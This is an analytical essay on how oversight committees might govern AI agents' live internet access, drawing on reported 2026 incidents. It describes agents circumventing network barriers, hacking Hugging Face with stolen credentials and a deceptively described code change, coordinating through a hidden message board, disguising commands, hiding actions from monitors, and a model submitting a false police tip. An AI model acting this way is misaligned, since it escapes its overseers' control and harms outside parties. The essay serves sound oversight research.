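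Several cases started with a broken or unclear task. When a university's analysis tool gave an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in the server and ran the calculations there itself. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected a confirmation page to follow.

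On 18 July Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip claiming to remember someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to the department's crime centre. Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but had not mentioned submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

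Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police department called the delay unacceptable. OpenAI's monitoring took about 15 minutes to detect its agent on 20 September.

Better monitoring accounts for part of the difference, since the tip came before most of the improvements both companies made over the summer. The kind of access probably matters more. The September agent had no permission to contact any live site, so any outside connection was a sign of trouble. Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be on the web, and a form sent to the police looks much like any other browser traffic. Recognising the problem required reading the message and comparing it with the page. Each time a committee widens an agent's access, it therefore gives the agent more opportunities for misconduct and makes that misconduct harder to detect.

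### How the two companies withdrew live access

Anthropic tightened access in stages. After its July discoveries, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. By the end of August it had resumed both, with software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review.

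On 9 October Anthropic extended its ban on live internet access to all internal evaluations. The ban had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the ban will remain until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic dropped some public tests and moved others offline. It also tested its new blocking tools on the cases it had reported. The tools stopped every one, but these were cases the company already knew about, as in OpenAI's July replay.

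The ban does not cover customers, and the report announced no changes to web access in the products they use. This difference may be justified, because released models come with safeguards that some test models lack. But the false tip came from a model already on sale that was doing an ordinary browsing task, so a ban on internal tests addresses only part of the risk.

OpenAI's pause after the September incident lasted 11 days, until 1 October. The company added two independent blocks to the network, either of which would have prevented the agent's connection. Before restarting, it also had teams of its own agents attack its research systems. According to the company's summary, reproduced by ETV Bharat, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways to break out of virtual machines,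 and a hidden way for agents to communicate with one another.

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it was moving the training of all its frontier models to a stored copy of the web. The company now requires its boundary to hold even when agents make "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it" (quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*), and it will keep the policy until better safeguards justify wider access. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, OpenAI claims that it can always prevent unauthorised access to the real internet. Its own attack exercise supports the weaker claim that its agents found no easy route they could use unnoticed.

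A stored web alone would not have prevented the September incident, because that agent already had one and the gap was in the barrier around it. The new policy's effectiveness therefore depends on the two added blocks and on continued test attacks against them, for which OpenAI has set aside a large amount of computing power.

OpenAI acknowledged in October that it could not yet disconnect its infrastructure from the internet entirely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom UNN quotes, thinks disconnection would require research teams to work inside the data centres, at great cost and with uncertain security benefits. An OpenAI security engineer adds that training runs need many outside tools and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments. Each change could introduce the kind of mistake that left Anthropic's tests online.

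The restrictions on training were still in place on 28 October, when Kitson (2026) described them in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI's November policy kept them for the research stage.

### Which failures a committee could have prevented

Misconfiguration, active circumvention and failure to stop need different remedies, and some incidents involved more than one of them. The September agent searched for a way past its network restrictions, found a faulty setting, and kept running for hours after staff knew about it. The police tip fits none of the three categories, because the model misused access it was supposed to have.

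| Failure | Main cases | What a committee could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's four incidents, Meta's incident, part of 20 September | Proof before each test that the connection is closed |
| Active circumvention | Hugging Face, 20 September | Tasks with a permitted solution, and a hard attack on the barrier before any restart |
| Failure to stop | 26 May, 27 June, 20 September | A stop by default, and regular drills |
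| Misuse of permitted access | The British test, the police tip | Access to read but not to post, or contact with named systems only |

The misconfigurations would have been the easiest failures for a committee to prevent. It could have refused permission until somebody showed that the test environment was closed, though it would not have found the faulty setting itself. Anthropic now asks its partners to show this before every evaluation, and to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision. A single inspection at the start of a contract would be less useful, because engineers keep changing the settings.

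Anthropic made a smaller change to the wording of prompts. Its partners should now write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The old wording was a claim about the test environment, and when it was false, it gave the models a reason to doubt that the systems they had reached were real.

A committee could not have listed the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents found, but it could have addressed the circumstances in which agents search for flaws. The agent of 8 May had no permitted way to finish its task, and the September agent began probing when its search tool failed. Anthropic likewise traces many of its October cases to unclear or impossible tasks. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes made the problem worse. In one run, according to Axios, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken,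 and some were rewarded for it. A committee could ask for evidence that each task has a permitted solution. This would presumably reduce escape attempts, but some tasks will always turn out to be harder than their designers thought.

The committee's best opportunity would have come on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the cyber tests two days after discovering that agents controlled an internal service. The engineers had blocked the flaws they knew about. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed rule, the technical team would have needed a new safety case and a supermajority vote. Members would probably have asked whether anyone had tried to break the rebuilt service, which is roughly what OpenAI did before its restart in October. They might still have missed the danger, because they would have relied for information on the leaders responsible for incident response, who did not yet appreciate that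 the agents were working together through a message board.

To prevent failures to stop a run, the committee has to set rules before an emergency. Its members could not have met within half an hour on 27 June, but months earlier they could have required whoever was on call to stop a run after any unauthorised movement through the network. Such a rule would very probably have ended that run. It might not have protected Hugging Face, since OpenAI did stop the agents on 5 July and others escaped after the restart. Stopping a run gives the developer time, which it then has to use to find weaknesses that nobody has reported yet.

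The September run shows the risk of relying on the rule alone. OpenAI had a 30-minute limit, an automatic stop and staff who responded to the alert within minutes, but the run still lasted for hours. The company could have found the fault with a drill, in which engineers plant a harmless breach and time how long the run takes to stop. Even a committee with little technical knowledge can ask for the result of the last drill, or withhold access until there has been one.

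Allowing the model to read live pages but not submit anything to them could also have prevented the police tip. Software would have to block the submissions, because Haiku 4.5 also submitted a form in a test where it was instructed not to. A simple ban on posting might not have stopped the model in the university case, where it succeeded by requesting files from a server, which is also how a browser reads a page.

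### Unmeasured risks and undetected breaches

The cyber tests exaggerate the danger from ordinary products in two ways. The models ran without safeguards that their released versions have, and testers told them to attack something, which few customers do. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The safeguard for autonomous work in its coding product would have blocked two of them. But the police tip did not involve cyber safeguards, and OpenAI's September agent had only been trying to identify the author of a blog post.

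It is also hard to tell whether newer models behave better. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Before acting, the newer models always wrote that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

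Most of the published facts come from the companies themselves. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the missed warnings in May and June and the alert of 19 July. Anthropic has given METR broader access to investigate the four evaluation incidents, including records from outside the incident dates.

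Some breaches may have gone undetected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 session records, missed the January incident because it left out a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. A later and far larger search found nothing else of similar severity. In late September OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' use of the internet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if agents had found weaknesses in another company's systems, that company would decide whether to disclose them.

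Slow detection can also make recent months look safer than they were. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the police tip and about seven months to find the January incident. If some breaches still take that long to detect, finding few in October and November would be weak evidence that the new restrictions were working. A committee that wanted to restore live access based on those months would have to wait until well into 2027 to know how many breaches had occurred.

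## Whether reviewers can judge what they are asked to approve

Anthropic was slow to find the January break-in partly because the company keeps so many records. A committee deciding whether an agent had earned wider access would similarly be unable to read most of what the agent had done, so it would rely on samples, software and other people's summaries.

### Too many records to read

A transcript is a record of everything the model read, wrote and did in one run. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

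Reading just 1% of the transcripts would have meant reading 4.81 million of them. At five minutes each, that would have taken about 401,000 hours, so Anthropic would have needed about 1,250 full-time reviewers to finish in eight weeks.

Reviewers who read a random 1% of runs would probably have missed all four incidents. The incidents consisted of seven runs, and a 1% sample has only about a 7% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.99^7). Random reading works for common faults but is likely to miss the rare ones that a committee worries about most.

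Five minutes is also much too short. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face attack, the agents' transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In five minutes, a reviewer would read 1,250 words.

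Anthropic therefore left most of the work to software. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed them and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe. This result is only partly reassuring, because the reviewer belonged to the same family of models as the agents under review and may have shared their blind spots. One of Anthropic's other monitors had already accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated.

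The difficulty of finding incidents also weakens rules about reporting them. European law requires developers to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt notice when a model gets around security controls. But as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, such duties begin only when the company knows about the incident. A committee's rule that access will narrow after "any breach" also depends on the developer finding the breach. A developer that searches badly will keep its access longer than one that searches well, unless the committee also sets a standard for the search.

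### What the investigators' AI assistants got wrong

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then invited them back twice to clarify how it had compiled the data and to give them a more complete set.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts. Even at a million tokens each, one person would need 36 years to read them. The researchers instead gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They then had trouble checking this analysis because it was long and hard to follow, and it often buried the most important findings.

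Some of the errors were simple. An agent preparing an early chart left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

The agents were also too charitable. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that summarised this episode didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent look at it, that agent suggested the first might have *overstated* the problem, since the other attackers had approved the change on their message board.

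Worse, GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied to the investigators about the evidence they asked it to review, since it had itself supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They saw no sign that it did, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. In at least 7% of the transcripts used as evidence, an agent had also disguised one command as another, although every case the researchers found was a small and obvious trial.

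METR says a sensible human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. Both claims are probably true, so a committee has little choice but to use such help.

A committee can ask for checks that don't require reading everything. To find out how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated from this that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A committee could ask for a similar check of any AI-written summary, with people comparing a random sample of it against the original records and counting the mistakes. It should also prefer an AI reviewer that is unrelated to the agent, if a good enough one exists.

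### What supervision needs to work

Manheim and Homewood divide supervision into control and oversight. Control needs either limits set in advance or a person who can judge on the spot what to allow. Oversight after the event is most useful when someone can still undo the harm, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

A second reviewer may catch a failure that the first was too tired to notice, but adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them would recognise the failure.

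Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure when nothing better is available. Coverage is the share of activity that is checked, detection is the share of failures that the check notices, and remediation is the share of noticed failures that are fixed in time. In an invented example, expert readers who check 1% of transcripts, notice 90% of the failures in them and always fix those would deal with 0.9% of all failures. An automatic monitor that checks everything, notices 70% of failures and stops 90% of those would deal with 63%, because its full coverage more than makes up for its lower detection and remediation.

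The measure's obvious weakness is that it counts a leaked password the same as a failed login. I still expect it to improve most discussions of human review, because the first number is often missing from them.

A committee also has to decide which part of this work to do itself. Manheim and Homewood cite Cullen and Brennan, who studied investment fund boards and found that a board cannot control, monitor and oversee a company all at once. A committee on AI access would have the same problem. It meets too rarely to monitor the agent, but it can set the limits and check whether the people and software monitoring the agent are effective.

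### People as a check on automated systems

Many governments have tried to make automated decisions safe by requiring a person to review them. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable by adding a safeguard that doesn't work.

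One reason reviewers may misjudge requests is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's judgment even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students on a simulated flight task. All the students had the same instrument readings, but some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

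Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms, a normal part of their work, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists scored about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

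Rare failures are even harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day is looking for failures that are at least as rare.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI help generally did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as an approver does.

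These experiments tested quick judgments about single cases, so they are strong evidence against having someone approve each of an agent's actions. They are much weaker evidence about a committee that spends an afternoon on one question. Green's own proposal suits such a committee well. He would require an agency to show that its plan for human oversight works in practice before it adopts an algorithm, and would put that evidence to public review. The committee could likewise require a developer to show how many planted faults its reviewers catch before counting those reviewers as a safeguard.

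### How well existing boards decide

Research ethics boards are the obvious comparison, because they decide in advance whether a risky activity may go ahead, and the applicant usually knows more about it than the board does.

Reviewers often disagree with each other. Angell and colleagues (2006) compared the decisions of three British committees on the same 18 applications, and the committees agreed on 11. After allowing for chance, the agreement was slight (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

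Lee Green and colleagues (2006) needed approval for one low-risk health services study at 43 American veterans' clinics. One board exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too dangerous. Twelve sites requested changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

Boards can also miss problems in the proposals they review. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office invented a medical device company and sent three boards a proposal to test its surgical gel on patients. Two boards refused, but the third approved the trial, even though it was dangerous and the gel didn't exist. A committee on AI access would depend just as heavily on documents from the applicant, which is a good reason to let the committee send its own testers.

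The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court may be a closer comparison for approval rates than any ethics board. It decides in secret whether the US government may have access to people's communications, and it usually hears only the government's side. In 2012 the government made 1,789 applications for electronic surveillance and withdrew one. The court denied none of the rest and modified 40.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's high approval rate suggests a rubber stamp, but alone doesn't prove it. The court's presiding judge reported that about 24% of applications over three months in 2013 had changed substantially after the court's questions. Applicants also learn not to request what the court would refuse. More worrying, the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, contained 17 significant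 errors and omissions. The court had approved that surveillance four times. Its judges had presumably read the applications carefully, but no one appearing before them had an interest in pointing out what was missing.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A deceptive agent might behave well because it is in a trial, which a drug can't do. An agent also improvises much of its method, while a drug trial follows a protocol that the board has read. And ethics boards have decades of earlier trials to learn from. A committee on AI access does have one advantage over an ethics board, which can't give the same patient the same first dose twice. The committee can have the same model run again from the same moment with one fact changed, as Anthropic did with its incidents.

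### The assessors inside OpenAI

If a committee can't read the records and shouldn't trust the applicant's summary, it needs outsiders who can investigate for themselves. OpenAI has tried several versions of this in 2026, and METR took part in most of them.

In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through its API, with access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

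A pilot review from 21 July to 11 August went much deeper. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

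This is the best evidence so far that outside reviewers can judge what they are asked to approve. Two people found serious flaws in three weeks, while the Hugging Face investigators struggled for six days with more text than they could read. The difference is partly that testing a safeguard produces a result others can check, such as an action that should have triggered an alert and didn't.

The public learned little of it at the time. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not reveal on their own where OpenAI had removed something. The Hugging Face investigators had better terms because, although OpenAI could remove any non-public information, they could state whether the removals mattered to their conclusions. They also admitted that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that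 this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work inside the company as embedded assessors. The terms of the agreements differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length or extent | What it may see | Main limits |
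|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts, monitoring records | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some staff | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
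| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misalignment | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests and results, safety case documents, some staff | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Training runs while they are under way | Internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

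METR can choose what to look for in its one run. A second METR assessment would cover the monitoring system, but it depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week pilot as a review of how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. That review should be very interesting to a committee, because the committee would be reading the results of those tests.

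Under Apollo's terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and these are broad enough to cover most of what a company might prefer to keep private.

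OpenAI also wants time to repair problems before assessors publish them, according to the principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a weakness that an agent or a thief could use. But an oversight committee should get the finding immediately, since it may have to decide about access during the repair.

### The complaint about employee-level access

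In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can also approve the members of some research teams.

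Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wants to drop it quietly. Being fired gives all three a reason to be harsh, but few people know better than Korbak what outside investigators need.

OpenAI calls the same arrangement "deep access". According to its statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive source code, saved models, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the researchers responsible. The company told NPR that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm what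 they have learned informally.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because an assessor may see a lot of code but very few conversations. Code and a working copy of the system are probably enough to test a monitor, as the summer pilot suggests. To find out why staff let a run continue on 27 June after a security alert, an assessor would need to read their messages to each other and question them without their employer choosing who talks. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. I think this is the most serious gap, because a committee's conditions do little good if nobody outside the company can check whether staff follow them.

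The critics are right about the promise itself. No ordinary employee works under these restrictions. Anthropic's agreement with METR about its four incidents appears more generous. It initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended if both agree, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. But it covers an investigation of particular events, and committees will also need people who stay after the investigation ends.

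### Which decisions suit a committee

A committee that meets one day a month and gives each question an hour can settle about 80 questions a year. The British cyber test alone had 122 runs, each with many actions. The committee therefore cannot review individual actions, except for a few that are rare, easy to understand and able to wait, such as a large purchase or the release of a research result. Even those need a reviewer with the time and authority to refuse, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this person should see very few a day.

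Rules, thresholds and levels of access are much better suited to review. There are few of them, they can wait for a meeting, and somebody can test them beforehand. Members don't need to understand an agent's code to decide that it may read 20 named sites but post to none, or that its permission ends after a month.

A threshold can also turn a technical question into one that lay members can judge. Suppose the committee requires a monitor to catch at least 95% of serious breaches. Testers could plant 59 breaches without warning the staff on duty. If the true rate were below 95%, the chance of catching all 59 would be under 5% (0.95^59 is about 0.048), so a perfect score would be good evidence that the monitor meets the standard. If the monitor missed one, the testers would need to run a longer test. The members would only have to ask who had designed the breaches, how closely they resembled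 real ones, and whether the runs had stopped.

The test can't cover a kind of breach that nobody has thought of, and the agents of 2026 found several. Before the committee renews the agent's access, it should have the outside testers add each new kind of breach to the test and run it again. Writing the threshold down should also help with the inconsistency seen in ethics boards, since two panels with the same test results and pass mark have less room to disagree.

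## Who appoints the supervisors and who can overrule them

A committee that requires monitors to catch 95% of serious breaches has to keep to that figure when the developer wants an exception. Whether it does depends largely on who appoints its members and who can replace them or reverse their decisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body meant to put safety ahead of profit. In September 2026 six companies, including both of these, promised the White House that each would have a board committee and an outside auditor for its safeguards. Public authorities could also provide some of the oversight. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, and the European Commission can restrict models on the European Union's market. In November California asked a court to change how OpenAI operates.

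| Body | Who appoints it | What it can order | Control of daily access | Who can reverse it | Known actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Safety measures, and delays or halts to releases | No | The same board, by changing the members | None public, because its proceedings are confidential |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Election and removal of most of the company's directors | No | A large majority of shareholders, under the 2023 design | Has appointed directors; its part in the 2026 pauses is unclear |
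| Board committee under the accord | Each company's board | Repair of problems that staff or auditors report | No | The same board | The promise dates from September 2026 |
| Outside auditor under the accord | Each company | Nothing; it assesses and reports | No | The company, by choosing another auditor | The promise dates from September 2026 |
| US Homeland Security (proposed) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Anything from limits on users to full shutdown | Only through an emergency order | Presumably the courts | None; the power is only in a bill |
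| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model on the EU market | No | The EU's courts | Its enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California's courts | The governor or the voters | Changes to a company's practices | Only if an injunction covers it | Higher courts | No ruling yet |

The companies' own staff, not these bodies, decide day to day what an agent may access. The bodies therefore matter only as far as they can stop the staff or change the rules the staff work under.

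### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charitable assets in their states, could have sued to block the change. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated for a year and a half and secured concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety.

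The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* sets out the main terms of OpenAI's oversight. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, under the formal control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. A committee of four can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about safety decisions. Under Delaware's published terms, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

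Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. OpenAI mainly gave up the freedom to abolish the committee quietly, since it would now have to answer to two state attorneys general. The committee is still only partly independent. Altman left it in 2024, but its three members besides Kolter also sat on OpenAI's board when the agreements took effect, so they shared responsibility for the success of the business they were overseeing.

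The more serious limit is that the committee's clearest power is over releases. The model that posted to GitHub was in internal use, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The committee can also require safety measures, and that power might cover training runs and internal tests, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used it that way.

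OpenAI's public accounts of its 2026 pauses and restarts do not show the committee taking part. Its July and August posts describe decisions by the company and its teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the August post as saying "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the decision to Altman and the company.

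In the more surprising September case, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. The committee has the power to hold back a release, but *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes only Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on the reasons. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

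The committee may have advised on all of these decisions. In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee is active. OpenAI could publish the date, question and outcome of each decision while keeping the technical reasons private.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has more power over the company than Kolter's committee has over OpenAI, but it is less directly involved with the models. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the trust's structure, based on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by itself, so it would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him.

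The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and they choose their own successors. In 2026 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Their experience in economics, global health, national security and law prepares them well to choose directors but poorly to judge whether a network filter works.

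Trustees who wanted to disconnect a research agent from the live web could replace the directors, who could then have managers instruct the engineers, but nobody would do this over one agent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust does not manage the company's daily operations. The trust is therefore unlikely to have ordered any of Anthropic's pauses, though it is unclear whether the company consulted it.

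The board's safety and risk committee would be a more natural place for such decisions. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's industry at least has long experience with independent boards that stop trials. But two members are too few to decide about permanent risks, because if one were absent, the other would decide alone.

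Anthropic's founders are also hard to overrule. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* that the seven co-founders jointly control a share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including electing the directors the trust does not choose. This protects the company from investors who want faster releases, but the founders may want them too if they fear falling behind a rival. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the board committee for nominations and governance. Nasdaq would normally require that committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

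The trust can lose its powers. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change those powers without the trustees' agreement. The Standard reports that the company has also planned for the trust's stock passing to someone who does not share its mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. But under Delaware law only shareholders with enough stock can sue to enforce that duty, so a hospital could not sue to enforce it if an Anthropic agent damaged the hospital's records.

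OpenAI's history suggests that the power to dismiss people is hard to use. Its board removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. All but one of the directors who had voted to remove him then lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but the company could not function without people who refused to accept the decision.

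A trust that replaced directors over a profitable model could expect a similar fight. Refusing a single permission gives fewer people a reason to resist. A supervisor that can use modest powers every month may therefore restrain a company more than one that can only replace its leadership.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

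Each company promised four layers of checks. It will have technical controls, including some to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will make sure the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess them. An independent board committee will receive reports from both and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* prints much of the wording.

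The accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves. Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, so it could replace one it finds too strict. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to standards their clients did not write, and a regulator can bar them from the profession.

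The accord may change little for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both already have a board safety committee. The published wording does not expressly let the committee stop a training run or refuse an agent access. A board could add that power to the committee's charter without anyone's permission, and whether it does so would be a simple test of how seriously the company takes its promise.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

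Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would not give officials a switch of their own. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would have to be able to do the following:

- stop a model from processing new requests
- restrict or end users' access, and block suspicious accounts
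- reduce the model's computing power
- disable individual capabilities
- shut the model down completely

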